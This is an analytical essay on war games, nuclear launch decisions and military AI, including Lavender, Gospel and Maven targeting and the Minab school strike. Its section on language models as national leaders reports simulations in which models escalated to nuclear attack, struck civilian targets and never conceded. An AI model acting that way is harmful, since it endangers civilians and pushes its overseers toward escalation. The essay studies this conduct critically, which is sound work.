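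### Two games with the same name

RAND's mathematicians built their version to test strategies. Tests are only useful if others can repeat them, so the mathematicians fixed the rules and quantified politics. The players jointly ran 19 countries, each with an economy of five commodities. They could trade, form alliances, sabotage rivals, or fight a conventional or atomic war. Olaf Helmer, one of the designers, wanted experts to use their judgment in writing the rules but not in playing. He described a player as "something like an analogue computer" that takes in stimuli and produces decisions.

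This game represented a hydrogen bomb as a row of percentages, such as a loss of 50% of the target's capital, 30% of its population and 30% of its forces. In one play, the American and Soviet sides opened with hydrogen bombs, and a third player, who controlled an invented Middle East, then occupied both countries. The final play covered about two years of game time and ended in atomic war.

RAND's social scientists thought the model unrealistic. A group that included Hans Speier and Herbert Goldhamer built a rival version and played it four times between February 1955 and April 1956. Specialists acted as senior officials in Washington, Moscow and Western Europe, and could do anything the referees considered feasible for those governments. They made their moves in secret, though the referees might leak part of a move or spread false information about it. A "Committee on Nature" added events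 that no government controls, such as famines and the deaths of important people. The designers kept play slow so people could argue. For the fourth round, three senior diplomats joined RAND's staff for a month of nearly full-time play.

None of the four rounds went nuclear. W.P. Davison, a RAND researcher, wrote that players felt a "crushing responsibility" and sometimes found the game exhausting. Players who had demanded bold policies in print or in the classroom became as cautious as the leaders they had criticised. After a later version at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a staunchly Democratic student said that for the first time in his life he sympathised with John Foster Dulles, the Republican secretary of state.

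### Whether emotion made the difference

Emery explains this with Aristotle's practical wisdom, which Ringquist and Thompson also want officers to keep, and with David Hume's view that moral judgment depends on sympathy. He found no explicit moral arguments in the surviving records of either game. In the professional language of strategists at the time, talk of human suffering sounded amateurish. But he thinks the social scientists' players still made moral choices, because a realistic game let them feel how serious their decisions were. The mathematicians' players saw only percentages. He argues that self-interest cannot fully explain the difference, because it should have restrained both groups.

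Emery admits that the mathematicians' players may have had other reasons for using the bomb, such as not taking the game seriously or wanting to test its limits. The rules may also have given them a reason to strike first. According to the table of losses, an attack by a country that had already been hit that year did less damage, and the target lost 15% of its population instead of 30%. Except at the highest level of attack, a player who struck first seems to have done twice as much harm to the enemy's population as one who struck back. A player with ordinary feelings might have struck first for that reason.

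The social scientists' instructions encouraged the opposite. They told the Soviet and European teams to do what they thought their governments would really do. The real governments of 1955 were not using nuclear weapons, so even a player who felt nothing would have held back by following the instructions. The Americans were freer to choose their own strategy, but in one example, the Soviet team pursued a "peaceful" foreign policy, which gave the Americans little reason to attack.

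Four rounds are also very few. If each had carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, all four would still have ended without one about 20% of the time. Only two lasted more than a few days, and both of those would have ended without nuclear war 44% of the time. RAND's two games differed in their rules, players, instructions and secrecy, and any of these might account for the result. A proper test of Emery's theory would keep all of them the same and change only how vividly the players experienced the crisis.

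A larger set of games gives Emery's theory some support. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 games that MIT ran between 1958 and 1972 on the social scientists' model, with diplomats, officers and civilian strategists among the players. Players used nuclear weapons in only two. In a survey of 77 participants in MIT's games, 65% called their emotional involvement "extreme" or "intense". But Pauly found that players held back mainly because they feared retaliation, saw practical problems or worried about their country's reputation, and that they rarely said nuclear weapons were immoral. Emery replies that people are bad at explaining their own decisions and that strategists kept their moral doubts private. He may be right, but if his theory is consistent with players either discussing morality or staying silent about it, the records can't be evidence against it.

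In the MIT games that did go nuclear, American troops were facing serious defeat. The players who used the weapons were probably not emotionally numb and may have cared a great deal about those troops.

### From players to presidents

Nobody dies in a war game, which could distort the results in either direction. Players might be bolder than a real president because they have nothing to lose, or more cautious because no enemy has just killed thousands of their fellow citizens. In a 2017 survey, political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that a clear majority of Americans would approve of a nuclear attack on Iran that killed 2 million civilians if it saved 20,000 American soldiers. According to Stanford News (2017), they considered this a conservative test, since a survey cannot recreate the urgency and emotion that Americans felt in 1945. If they are right, real emotion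 would make a nuclear attack more likely, which is the opposite of what Emery found in his players.

Pauly found that experienced officials and strategists were more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than other players, so a game's outcome also depends on who plays. Games are therefore poor evidence of how often presidents would launch. They are better evidence that people behave differently once they have to make a decision, defend it to colleagues and live with the imagined results, because Davison compared the same people's behaviour inside and outside the game. Games might also give future leaders some sense of how serious such a decision is before they face a crisis, without harming anyone.

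### Fisher's volunteer

Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor and expert on negotiation, wanted a president ordering a nuclear launch to confront the deaths it would cause. *The Heart of Deterrence* (Wellerstein, 2012) reprints his proposal, which first appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1981. An officer carrying the nuclear launch codes accompanies the president everywhere, and Fisher feared that a president could approve an attack in jargon such as "SIOP Plan One" (SIOP was the American nuclear war plan) without thinking of the dead. He suggested that surgeons implant the code in a capsule beside the heart of a volunteer, who would carry a heavy butcher knife. Fisher imagined the president saying, "George, I'm sorry but tens of millions must die," and having to kill the volunteer by hand to get the code.

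Fisher's friends in the Pentagon told him the proposal was terrible, because having to kill someone would "distort the President's judgment" and he "might never push the button". Task & Purpose's *Should Presidents Be Required To Physically Murder An Aide* compares it to Jonathan Swift's satirical plan for the Irish to eat their babies. The proposal succeeds as satire because Fisher's friends were appalled by one death in a procedure for killing millions.

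Their objection is better than it sounds. If a launch were justified despite tens of millions of deaths, one more death would hardly make it wrong. A president who accepts those deaths but cannot bring himself to stab George has refused because stabbing is horrible, which has no bearing on whether to launch. Fisher could answer that the president's judgment is already distorted, since nobody can feel tens of millions of deaths, and that having to kill George corrects it.

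These two accounts predict different behaviour. If killing George cures numbness, presidents should become more sensitive to numbers, and much more opposed to a strike that would kill 2 million people than to one that would kill 100,000. If it is only horrible, it should discourage both strikes about equally. It should also discourage a launch in response to a real attack as much as one in response to a false alarm like Petrov's. In that case, Fisher would have produced reluctance without discernment. (The delay might still help to expose a false alarm, but a locked box would cause delay too.)

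The president would also have to kill George only once, so a large attack would involve no more personal horror than a small one, and later launches would add none. After killing an innocent man with a knife, the president may also badly want the act to have been worthwhile.

### Numbness to large numbers

The psychologist Paul Slovic has long studied psychic numbing, the weakening of feeling as the number of victims grows. For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), he and his colleagues surveyed 2,957 American adults. Each read a mock news article about a ground war with Iran that the United States was expected to win, then chose between continuing it and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. In most versions, the bomb would prevent all further American deaths. Support for the bomb averaged 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6%, only four percentage points lower,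 among a separate group told it would kill 2 million.

Suppose that a president's feeling grows with the square root of the number of deaths. One death then weighs 1, and 20 million deaths weigh about 4,472. George's death adds only 1 to the total, even if the president counts it separately. To cure this weak response to large numbers, Fisher's proposal would have to change how the president's feeling grows with the number of deaths, so that he imagined each of the other victims dying as George did. Eatherly's correspondent Günther Anders thought this was impossible even for the dead of Hiroshima.

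The surveys also show that vivid concern for a few people can make someone willing to kill many others. Support for the smaller strike was 13.8% when the article did not mention American deaths and 50% when it predicted 40,000. More than one in five people chose a nuclear strike to save 100 soldiers. Women were more likely than men to choose the bomb whenever the article gave a figure for American deaths, and less likely when it gave none, apparently because they cared more about protecting the troops. Fisher's George is probably a young American naval officer, so killing him might remind the president how precious American lives are, which is the wrong lesson for deciding whether to bomb an Iranian city.

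Later in the survey, the researchers offered everybody both bombs. Among people who had first seen only the larger one, support for a nuclear strike of either size rose from 27.6% to 40.0%. "I hate that I'm thinking this way," wrote one, who called 100,000 deaths "kind of like a bargain". Slovic and his colleagues find this alarming, because advisers might offer a president the same choice. But these people were now also taking into account the difference between 100,000 and 2 million deaths. If one of them, picked at random, made the decision, the expected number of Iranian civilians killed by the bomb would fall from 552,000 to about 137,000. (This excludes any retaliation, and any later nuclear war that the first strike made easier to contemplate.) Across the two groups, 59 people stopped supporting any bombing once they saw both options.

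No published experiment seems to have tested Fisher's proposal. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* summarises the closest evidence, surveys from 2018, for an anti-war readership. Vivid information about what nuclear and conventional weapons do to a city made people less likely to support a nuclear strike, and so did an explicit risk of retaliation. A president might therefore get much of the benefit of Fisher's proposal from an honest briefing. But Fisher's Pentagon friends also predicted lower support, and it does not show that anyone's judgment improved. A war game could test this by showing some players film of the target city and making some of the warnings false. If the film improved their judgment, players who saw it would refuse more of the launches based on false warnings without refusing as many of the others.

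Slovic and his colleagues recommend that the options presented to a president always include non-nuclear ones, that procedures guarantee time to decide and organised dissent, and that no single person have the authority to launch. These measures would directly address the president's reasons for launching, whereas Fisher's proposal would require killing George whether those reasons were good or bad.

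### Deterrence and the willing president

The Pentagon's objection is strongest on deterrence, the prevention of an attack by threatening to retaliate. If an enemy believed that the president could never kill George, the threat would not deter them. But retaliation does not have to be certain to deter an attack. Suppose an enemy would gain 1 unit from an attack and lose 100 if the United States fired back. Attacking is a bad bet as long as the chance of retaliation is above 1%, so the requirement to kill George could reduce that chance from 90% to 10% without making an attack worthwhile. The requirement would do more damage to promises to use nuclear weapons first in defence of an ally, which are already doubtful and might become unbelievable.

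Leaders with scruples about ordering a nuclear strike have so far been able to keep quiet about them, but Fisher's procedure would make the difficulty of giving the order public. A reader's comment under Wellerstein's post, citing the historian Peter Hennessy, describes Denis Healey, a British defence secretary whose job included ordering retaliation if the prime minister could not. Healey later said he would not have given the order even after a nuclear attack on Britain. In exercises, however, he gave it, partly to keep the deterrent credible.

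Fisher's proposal would also restrain the wrong presidents, since a gentle one might be unable to kill George even when millions of lives depended on it, while a cruel one would hardly hesitate. Task & Purpose suggests that voters might start to elect people who were willing to use the knife. Slovic's team found that respondents with the most punitive attitudes, such as support for the death penalty and a belief that some people deserve to suffer, were almost five times as likely to choose a nuclear strike as the least punitive respondents.

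In the mid-1980s, the physicist Owen Chamberlain proposed a less bloody plan, in which the 200 most important political and military figures in each superpower would each send a relative to live in the other. Chamberlain admitted that this was "a gimmick", but it avoids one fault in Fisher's plan. The relatives would die in the attack itself, so leaders would share a risk that everyone else's family already faced. Like Fisher's plan, it would make the threat of retaliation less credible.

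### AI forecasts and the decision to go to war

Fisher worried that jargon would make nuclear war seem abstract. Neil Renic, who wrote *Crimes of Dispassion* with Elke Schwarz, has a similar worry about software that advises leaders on whether to fight at all. In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) considers two questions that seem well suited to AI. Under just war theory, the old tradition of argument about when war is permissible, leaders must consider whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success. Under a newer principle, they must consider whether a limited strike is likely to escalate into open war. Both are questions about probability, and AI can find patterns in far more data than any staff could read.

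Renic concedes that people have a "dismal" record of judgment about war. They have constantly overestimated their chances of victory and underestimated the losses. They have also made the opposite mistake, as when Western and Russian experts expected Ukraine to collapse within days in 2022. People have started foolish wars out of revenge, fear and frustration, and software has none of these feelings.

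Renic replies that success in war has no single definition that a system could learn to predict. For Ukraine, it might mean recovering Crimea, recovering the land lost since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Morale, will and luck also affect the outcome but are hard to measure. In Libya in 2011, a forecast of a quick NATO victory over Muammar Gaddafi would have been correct but no help with the political collapse that followed. Renic wants leaders to have a "tragic sensibility", meaning an awareness that foresight is limited, uncertainty is permanent and ambition in war is dangerous. He fears that confident percentage forecasts will weaken this awareness, and he wants governments to leave some room for deliberation.

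Renic's two main examples, Libya and Vietnam, show that leaders can ask too narrow a question without AI. In Vietnam, American officials trusted statistics and misjudged the enemy's will. Both cases support his view of what goes wrong, but they are weaker evidence that software would make it worse. A forecast could even encourage the humility he wants. A president who feels sure of victory might reconsider after reading that the chance is 55%, particularly if the software also listed what it could not measure.

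But it would be hard to know whether to believe the 55%. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance of victory in each of 20 wars. If it is right, anything from 10 to 18 victories would be unsurprising. If the true chance is only 55%, the most likely result is 11 victories, which is within that range. Even 20 wars might therefore not reveal the system's overconfidence, and few countries fight 20 comparable wars. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) points out a deeper problem. If a government attacks first because software classified enemy troop movements as preparation for an invasion, nobody can find out afterwards whether the enemy would have invaded. The same is true of a general's advice, but people have more experience of questioning generals than software.

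Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler are more hopeful. In a 2024 article on nuclear crises that Renic discusses, they argue that AI should complement human leaders, not replace them. Many crises get worse because each side mistakes the other's defensive steps for preparations to attack. AI might detect, for example, that an alarming troop movement matches a yearly exercise. A frightened leader might then realise that the other leader is frightened too, which may not be clear from the data alone. Holmes and Wheeler think that combining AI's analysis with a leader's insight could produce the empathy that keeps a crisis from escalating.

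Renic accepts that people and machines may each contribute something, but he thinks working with a machine also changes the person. He is especially worried about action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something to doing nothing, which leads goalkeepers to dive for penalties when they might do better to stand still. A system that constantly suggests actions to a leader could make waiting feel negligent.

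### Language models as national leaders

How AI would affect a crisis depends partly on what it recommends, and researchers have begun to study this by having language models play governments. One early comparison with people is now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso, Ganz and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan, and told language models to simulate teams of human players as accurately as possible. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive. Their simulated team discussions had a "farcical harmony", and whether the researchers described the players as pacifists or as sociopaths made no significant difference. A commander who replaced a staff with such a simulation would lose the disagreement that makes a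 staff useful.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 acting for opposing countries over several turns. All three models chose civilian targets, with violation rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA-3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini-2.5 ordered 0.90, so an army's choice of model could affect how often it strikes civilian targets. The average score for the civilian harm that the models accepted rose by about two-thirds, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. Drinkall compared the models with one another and not with people, and he does not claim that his results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave.

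In the most recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. The taboo against nuclear use did not stop the models from escalating, and a few games reached all-out nuclear attack. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Conflicts escalated faster when both sides' threats were highly credible, although credible threats are supposed to deter. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none made a concession or withdrew, even under acute pressure.

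The MIT players used nuclear weapons in only two of 26 games, but their results can't be compared directly with the models' because the crises, instructions and options were different. The models presumably lack dread, but this comparison doesn't show that. The human players in the RAND mathematicians' games were capable of dread, and they still exchanged hydrogen bombs when the game presented the bombs as percentages. To separate the effect of feeling from the effect of the game, researchers would have to put people and current models through the same crisis with the same choices.

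Even that would not test Holmes and Wheeler's proposal, in which a machine advises a human leader. In Slovic's surveys, people who had rejected a nuclear strike accepted a smaller one when they saw it beside something worse, and a test of the proposal could look for the same effect. An adviser that behaved like Payne's models might offer a president three levels of force and no way to back down, and the president could then see the lowest level as restraint.

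## AI target selection in Gaza and Iran

Armies already use software to present options to officers in real wars, though usually these are targets rather than levels of nuclear force. The best-documented cases are Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Both militaries say people made the final decisions. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed officers and officials who spoke to journalists, and some of it conflicts.

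### How Lavender and Gospel chose targets

Israel's military used two decision-support systems in Gaza. Gospel recommended buildings and other structures to bomb, and Lavender identified people as potential targets. The military has publicly praised Gospel's speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that Israel used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new system produced 100 a day.

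Lavender became widely known in April 2024, when the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war told him that Lavender gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely that person was to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software had learned from data about known fighters to look for signs such as sharing a WhatsApp group with one of them or changing phones every few months. Officers chose the minimum score for a target, so they could lengthen the list of targets by lowering that score. The list reportedly held 37,000 people at its longest.

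About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham's sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of them. Commanders then let officers act on the list without reviewing the evidence behind each name. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on the list by mistake. The true number could be higher under a narrower definition of a fighter. One source complained that the training data had included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run internal security ministry, whom he considered civilians. Lavender also reportedly flagged police officers, relatives of fighters and people using a phone that had once belonged to a fighter.

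One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. He described himself as a stamp of approval. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake, but his check could not catch other errors, such as a policeman whom the software had mistaken for a fighter.

The officers rushed because their commanders wanted targets at once, not because the list was too long to review carefully. One source said that superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. At 20 seconds a name, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes a name, the work would take about 6,200 hours. A team of 25 people working eight hours a day could finish that in a month, and Israeli intelligence could surely have assigned that many.

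Another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man on the list entered his family's home, and the air force often bombed him there. Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war the military allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior fighter. It reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions when the target was a senior commander.

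### What the Israeli military denied and what came out later

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and said it was not a list of people its forces could attack. The military also said analysts had to verify each target independently and officers assessed proportionality before each strike.

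Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a talk from early 2023, which the Guardian reported on soon after Abraham's investigation. The head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that found unknown members of Hamas by comparing people with known members. He said that people still made the decisions. His talk shows that the military had used machine learning to identify members of Hamas during the fighting of 2021, but not how officers used Lavender two years later.

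The claims about permitted civilian deaths have held up best. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives per strike. The limit had rarely reached ten in earlier wars in Gaza. The report drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. The military acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but maintained that it had followed the law.

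The reports of 90% accuracy and 20-second reviews come from Abraham's sources. Nobody outside the military seems to have tested Lavender, and the sources did not claim that every officer worked as quickly as the one who took 20 seconds per review. It is also unclear how many people Israel killed because their names were on the list. In August 2025, +972, Local Call and the Guardian reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. That was about 17% of the roughly 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had counted by then. The military disputed the figures, and the database would have missed unidentified fighters.

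### How Maven worked in the war against Iran

The American campaign relied on Maven, the Palantir platform that the Army had tried out in exercises. News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays the Washington Post, reports that Maven ran with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Before the war, the two together generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* adds that the system recommended weapons, taking into account stocks and past performance against similar targets, and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. (The Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic at the time over limits on military use of the model.)

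*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) discusses a video in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, describes the workflow. Staff used to move detections by hand through eight or nine separate systems. In Maven, they can identify a possible target and pass it to commanders in the same software.

The fullest account of the process is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based on interviews with officials. The officials placed Maven between the first intelligence reports and the later reviews. The kill chain has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Staff used to need hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, which includes assessing whether each one serves the operation's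 aims. Before the attack on Iran, they did much of that work in several minutes.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (Centcom), has said that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. Even if both statements are true, AI can influence those decisions by ranking targets. A commander who approves the top 50 entries on a ranked list has made 50 decisions, but the ranking influenced which 50 the commander considered. Lyngaas notes that the law makes commanders responsible for the outcome and sets no explicit limit on where in the kill chain they may use AI.

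NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* counts about 900 strikes in the campaign's first 12 hours, and most reports give about 1,000 targets for the first 24, though they differ on whether this includes Israel's share. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* puts the total at 13,000 strikes over 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the opening pace. The same article reports the Maven programme's claim that it has since accelerated targeting to 5,000 targets in a day.

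### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The death toll is uncertain, partly because foreign journalists had almost no access to the town. Bloomberg reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media first reported 165 deaths, many of them children, and later reported that at least 168 children had died. ARY News' *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives a toll of 168 students and 14 teachers.

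President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. By early March, a preliminary Pentagon review had found that the United States was probably responsible. ARY News described this as the Pentagon accepting responsibility, but Bloomberg reported in September that the government had still not publicly done so. Trump had said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

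That September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission reached the same finding about a strike in Lamerd on the same day, which scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and a residential area and killed 22 people. A White House spokeswoman replied that Iran was the only party to the conflict that had committed war crimes.

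The error began with an old database entry. The school stood on land that once belonged to a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls beside a football pitch. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes at the site but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database continued to list the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

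The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* mentions an earlier New York Times finding that targeting staff had used satellite images about seven years old that did not show the school. The dates do not quite fit, since an image from 2019 should have shown the football pitch. Either the images were older or nobody recognised what was in them.

The reporting so far does not establish that Maven nominated the school. Gupta (2026) points out in *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* that a former senior defense official warned the Washington Post against assuming so, because the site had probably been on American target lists for years. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that somebody entered the site into Maven along with other possible targets, and that it was among those recommended for the first day. Nobody has reported whether the software moved the site up the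 list or what part Claude played, if any. The officials also said that some people at Centcom expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence but could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows its software was at fault.

The full investigation has been almost complete for months, but the Pentagon has not published it. In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff not to expect its release before the midterm elections on 3 November, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Members of both houses of Congress have proposed requiring the Pentagon to release the report. On 10 November, the House blocked a resolution to impeach Hegseth that cited, among other things, his reported cuts to an office for reducing civilian harm, according to The Korea Times'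 *House Republicans quash effort to impeach Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). As of 22 November, the Pentagon had still not given an official cause for the school strike, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian summary of reporting by The Atlantic.

### The military case for speed

Commanders have good reasons to want faster targeting. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so an army that needs an hour to approve a strike will miss it. The planners of the Iran campaign wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. If speed shortens a war or stops missiles from landing on a city, it saves civilians too, and critics of fast targeting should count those lives.

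The best evidence is about staffing. The comparison between 20 soldiers with Maven and about 2,000 people in 2003 comes from a Georgetown University study of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, cited by The Decoder. The study examined how much work a small team could do, mainly in exercises. It did not measure how often the team would have mistakenly targeted schools. Evidence on speed is also fairly strong. Cooper said that the first day's attack was twice the scale of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and NDTV reports that the kill chain, which could once take 72 hours, now takes a few hours.

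There is much less evidence for the claim that AI makes strikes more precise. In Minab, the missiles seem to have hit their intended target, so better guidance would not have helped. Outsiders also cannot easily compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that when asked about reportedly AI-assisted strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the Pentagon replied that it could not determine whether AI had been used. A military that does not record when it uses AI cannot know whether the software reduces errors.

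Speed has not brought victory over Iran either. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively blocked. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Maven may have worked as its users intended while their strategy for winning was wrong.

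The argument from fleeting targets does not apply to the school, because a building does not move. The United States may have had to hit hundreds of fixed sites within hours to achieve surprise, but it did not have to check them that quickly. The Minab site had probably been on target lists for years, and an analyst could have looked at a new photograph of it at any time in those years.

Some of the labour that software saves could also go to this checking. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare a target with a recent satellite image and search other databases for notes about it, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or ten hours each for 50 people. That many people would be a small fraction of the staff that Maven is supposed to have made unnecessary. Under Hegseth, the Pentagon instead cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's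 own team shrank from ten to one. None of these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews were optional but had become routine after the Kabul strike of 2021, and they included mapping the civilians around a target. Officials cited by Bloomberg were unsure whether a review would have raised questions about the site.

### Overseeing decisions at machine speed

At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Critics there also warned that targeting might move faster than people can authenticate it, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). A week later, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026) reported on a letter in which Democratic lawmakers complained that the Pentagon had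 put adopting AI ahead of governing it.

In a 2026 essay for War on the Rocks, Dan Summers accepts much of this criticism but does not want armies to slow down. He argues that Western militaries cannot use AI at full speed while keeping review methods designed for human speed. He wants them to redesign oversight, starting by agreeing on which judgments must remain human, above all whether to make a strike that the law permits. In British practice, a legal adviser addresses whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser whether it would be wise.

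Summers imagines a commander responsible for many coalition deaths, hiding in a compound near an important cultural site. A strike would be lawful. But the commander is also in secret ceasefire talks, which a strike would almost certainly end, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. Summers thinks that no algorithm can resolve this and that a person has to weigh the options and answer for the choice.

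He would use AI for much of the rest. It could remind commanders of relevant precedents or an ally's objections, and a separate system could serve as a permanent red team, challenging each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. In effect, this would restore some of the disagreement that software has helped to remove. Palantir has taken a step in this direction since Minab. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and has already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work.

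Such a tool could be very useful. Suppose that 10 targets in a list of 1,000 are out of date, and that the tool catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Four analysts could check the roughly 58 flagged targets in a day, at half an hour each. But even with this better tool, they would repeat Centcom's mistake if they assumed that it caught every out-of-date target and so checked the remaining 942 less carefully than before. Two of those would still be out of date.

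Summers anticipates problems like this, warning that software may determine which options a commander sees, that questioning a machine's reasoning could use up the time it saved, and that investigators cannot learn from a recommendation nobody can trace. He treats these as issues the design must address. He is less convincing when he argues that commanders will want good safeguards because a mistake could end their careers and perhaps send them to prison. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul strike, and nine months after Minab it had not published an explanation.

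He also calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each decision. The arithmetic is correct, but the figure does not measure how long anyone spent on a target. Ten teams working in parallel would have had over 14 minutes for each one, and staff had begun preparing the first day's list before the war. A thousand strikes in a day therefore need not mean careless review. An army that wants to carry out that many can add reviewers or start earlier, and if it does neither, it is responsible for the short review time.

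### What each campaign lost

The campaigns in Gaza and Iran both reduced the time and labour spent selecting each target. This is the only part of war's messiness that disappeared in the same way in both, while the other parts disappeared for different reasons in each.

If Abraham's sources are right, officers in Gaza knew that about one name in ten on the list was wrong, but they knew this only as an overall rate. One source said that the military treated mistakes statistically. An officer who knows that 10% of the list is wrong has no reason to stop at any particular name, and in 20 seconds he is unlikely to find one. Officers also lost the chance to disagree with each other about a target. Before the war, the military mostly reserved bombing men in their homes for senior figures, and several people would first build the case against each one. During the war, with tens of thousands of junior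 suspects on the list, a single officer could approve dozens in a day.

Somebody at Centcom had noticed the problem in Minab seven years before the missiles hit. The doubt existed in writing, but the people choosing targets never saw it. Some of them seem to have stopped questioning targets because they thought Maven was checking them. Most of the specialists whose job was to ask about civilians had lost their posts. The reviewers before the 1999 embassy strike had also relied on earlier checks, but in 2026 some people relied on a check that the software did not perform.

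David Leslie, an ethicist who has watched demonstrations of military AI, told the Guardian that people may feel detached from a strike when a machine has done the thinking for them. He calls this "cognitive off-loading". This is plausible, but no published account describes what the people who approved the strike on the school felt, and a crew launching missiles at distant coordinates in 2003 probably didn't feel much more than they did.

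An officer who had used Lavender in Gaza said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone there had lost people on 7 October, he said. "The machine did it coldly. And that made it easier." Arkin could cite the officer's preference for the machine over a grieving soldier to support his own view that grief and anger make people dangerous. Renic and Schwarz could cite the remark that the machine made killing easier. Another of Abraham's sources thought the limits on civilian deaths were so permissive that they had an element of revenge. If he was right, anger had already shaped the rules for bombing the people Lavender named, even though Lavender kept it out of the choice of names.

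### Software, rules, data and tempo

Those rules probably did more harm in Gaza than Lavender's errors. If 1,000 strikes target junior suspects and 10% of the suspects are not fighters, misidentification kills 100 people. If each strike also kills two bystanders on average (an invented figure, far below the reported limit of 15 or 20), 2,000 more people die, 1,800 of them in strikes on correctly identified fighters. A perfect version of Lavender would have spared few of these bystanders. Stricter limits on civilian deaths, or a decision not to bomb junior fighters in their family homes, would have spared most of them.

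The order that let officers risk 20 civilians per strike dates from the first day of the war, about two weeks before commanders reportedly approved Lavender's list for wide use, so the software did not cause the permissive rules. But it made them far more destructive by adding many more targets. A rule that allows 20 deaths per strike does limited damage when intelligence staff can name only 50 targets a year. An assessment of Lavender's accuracy alone would therefore miss most of the harm.

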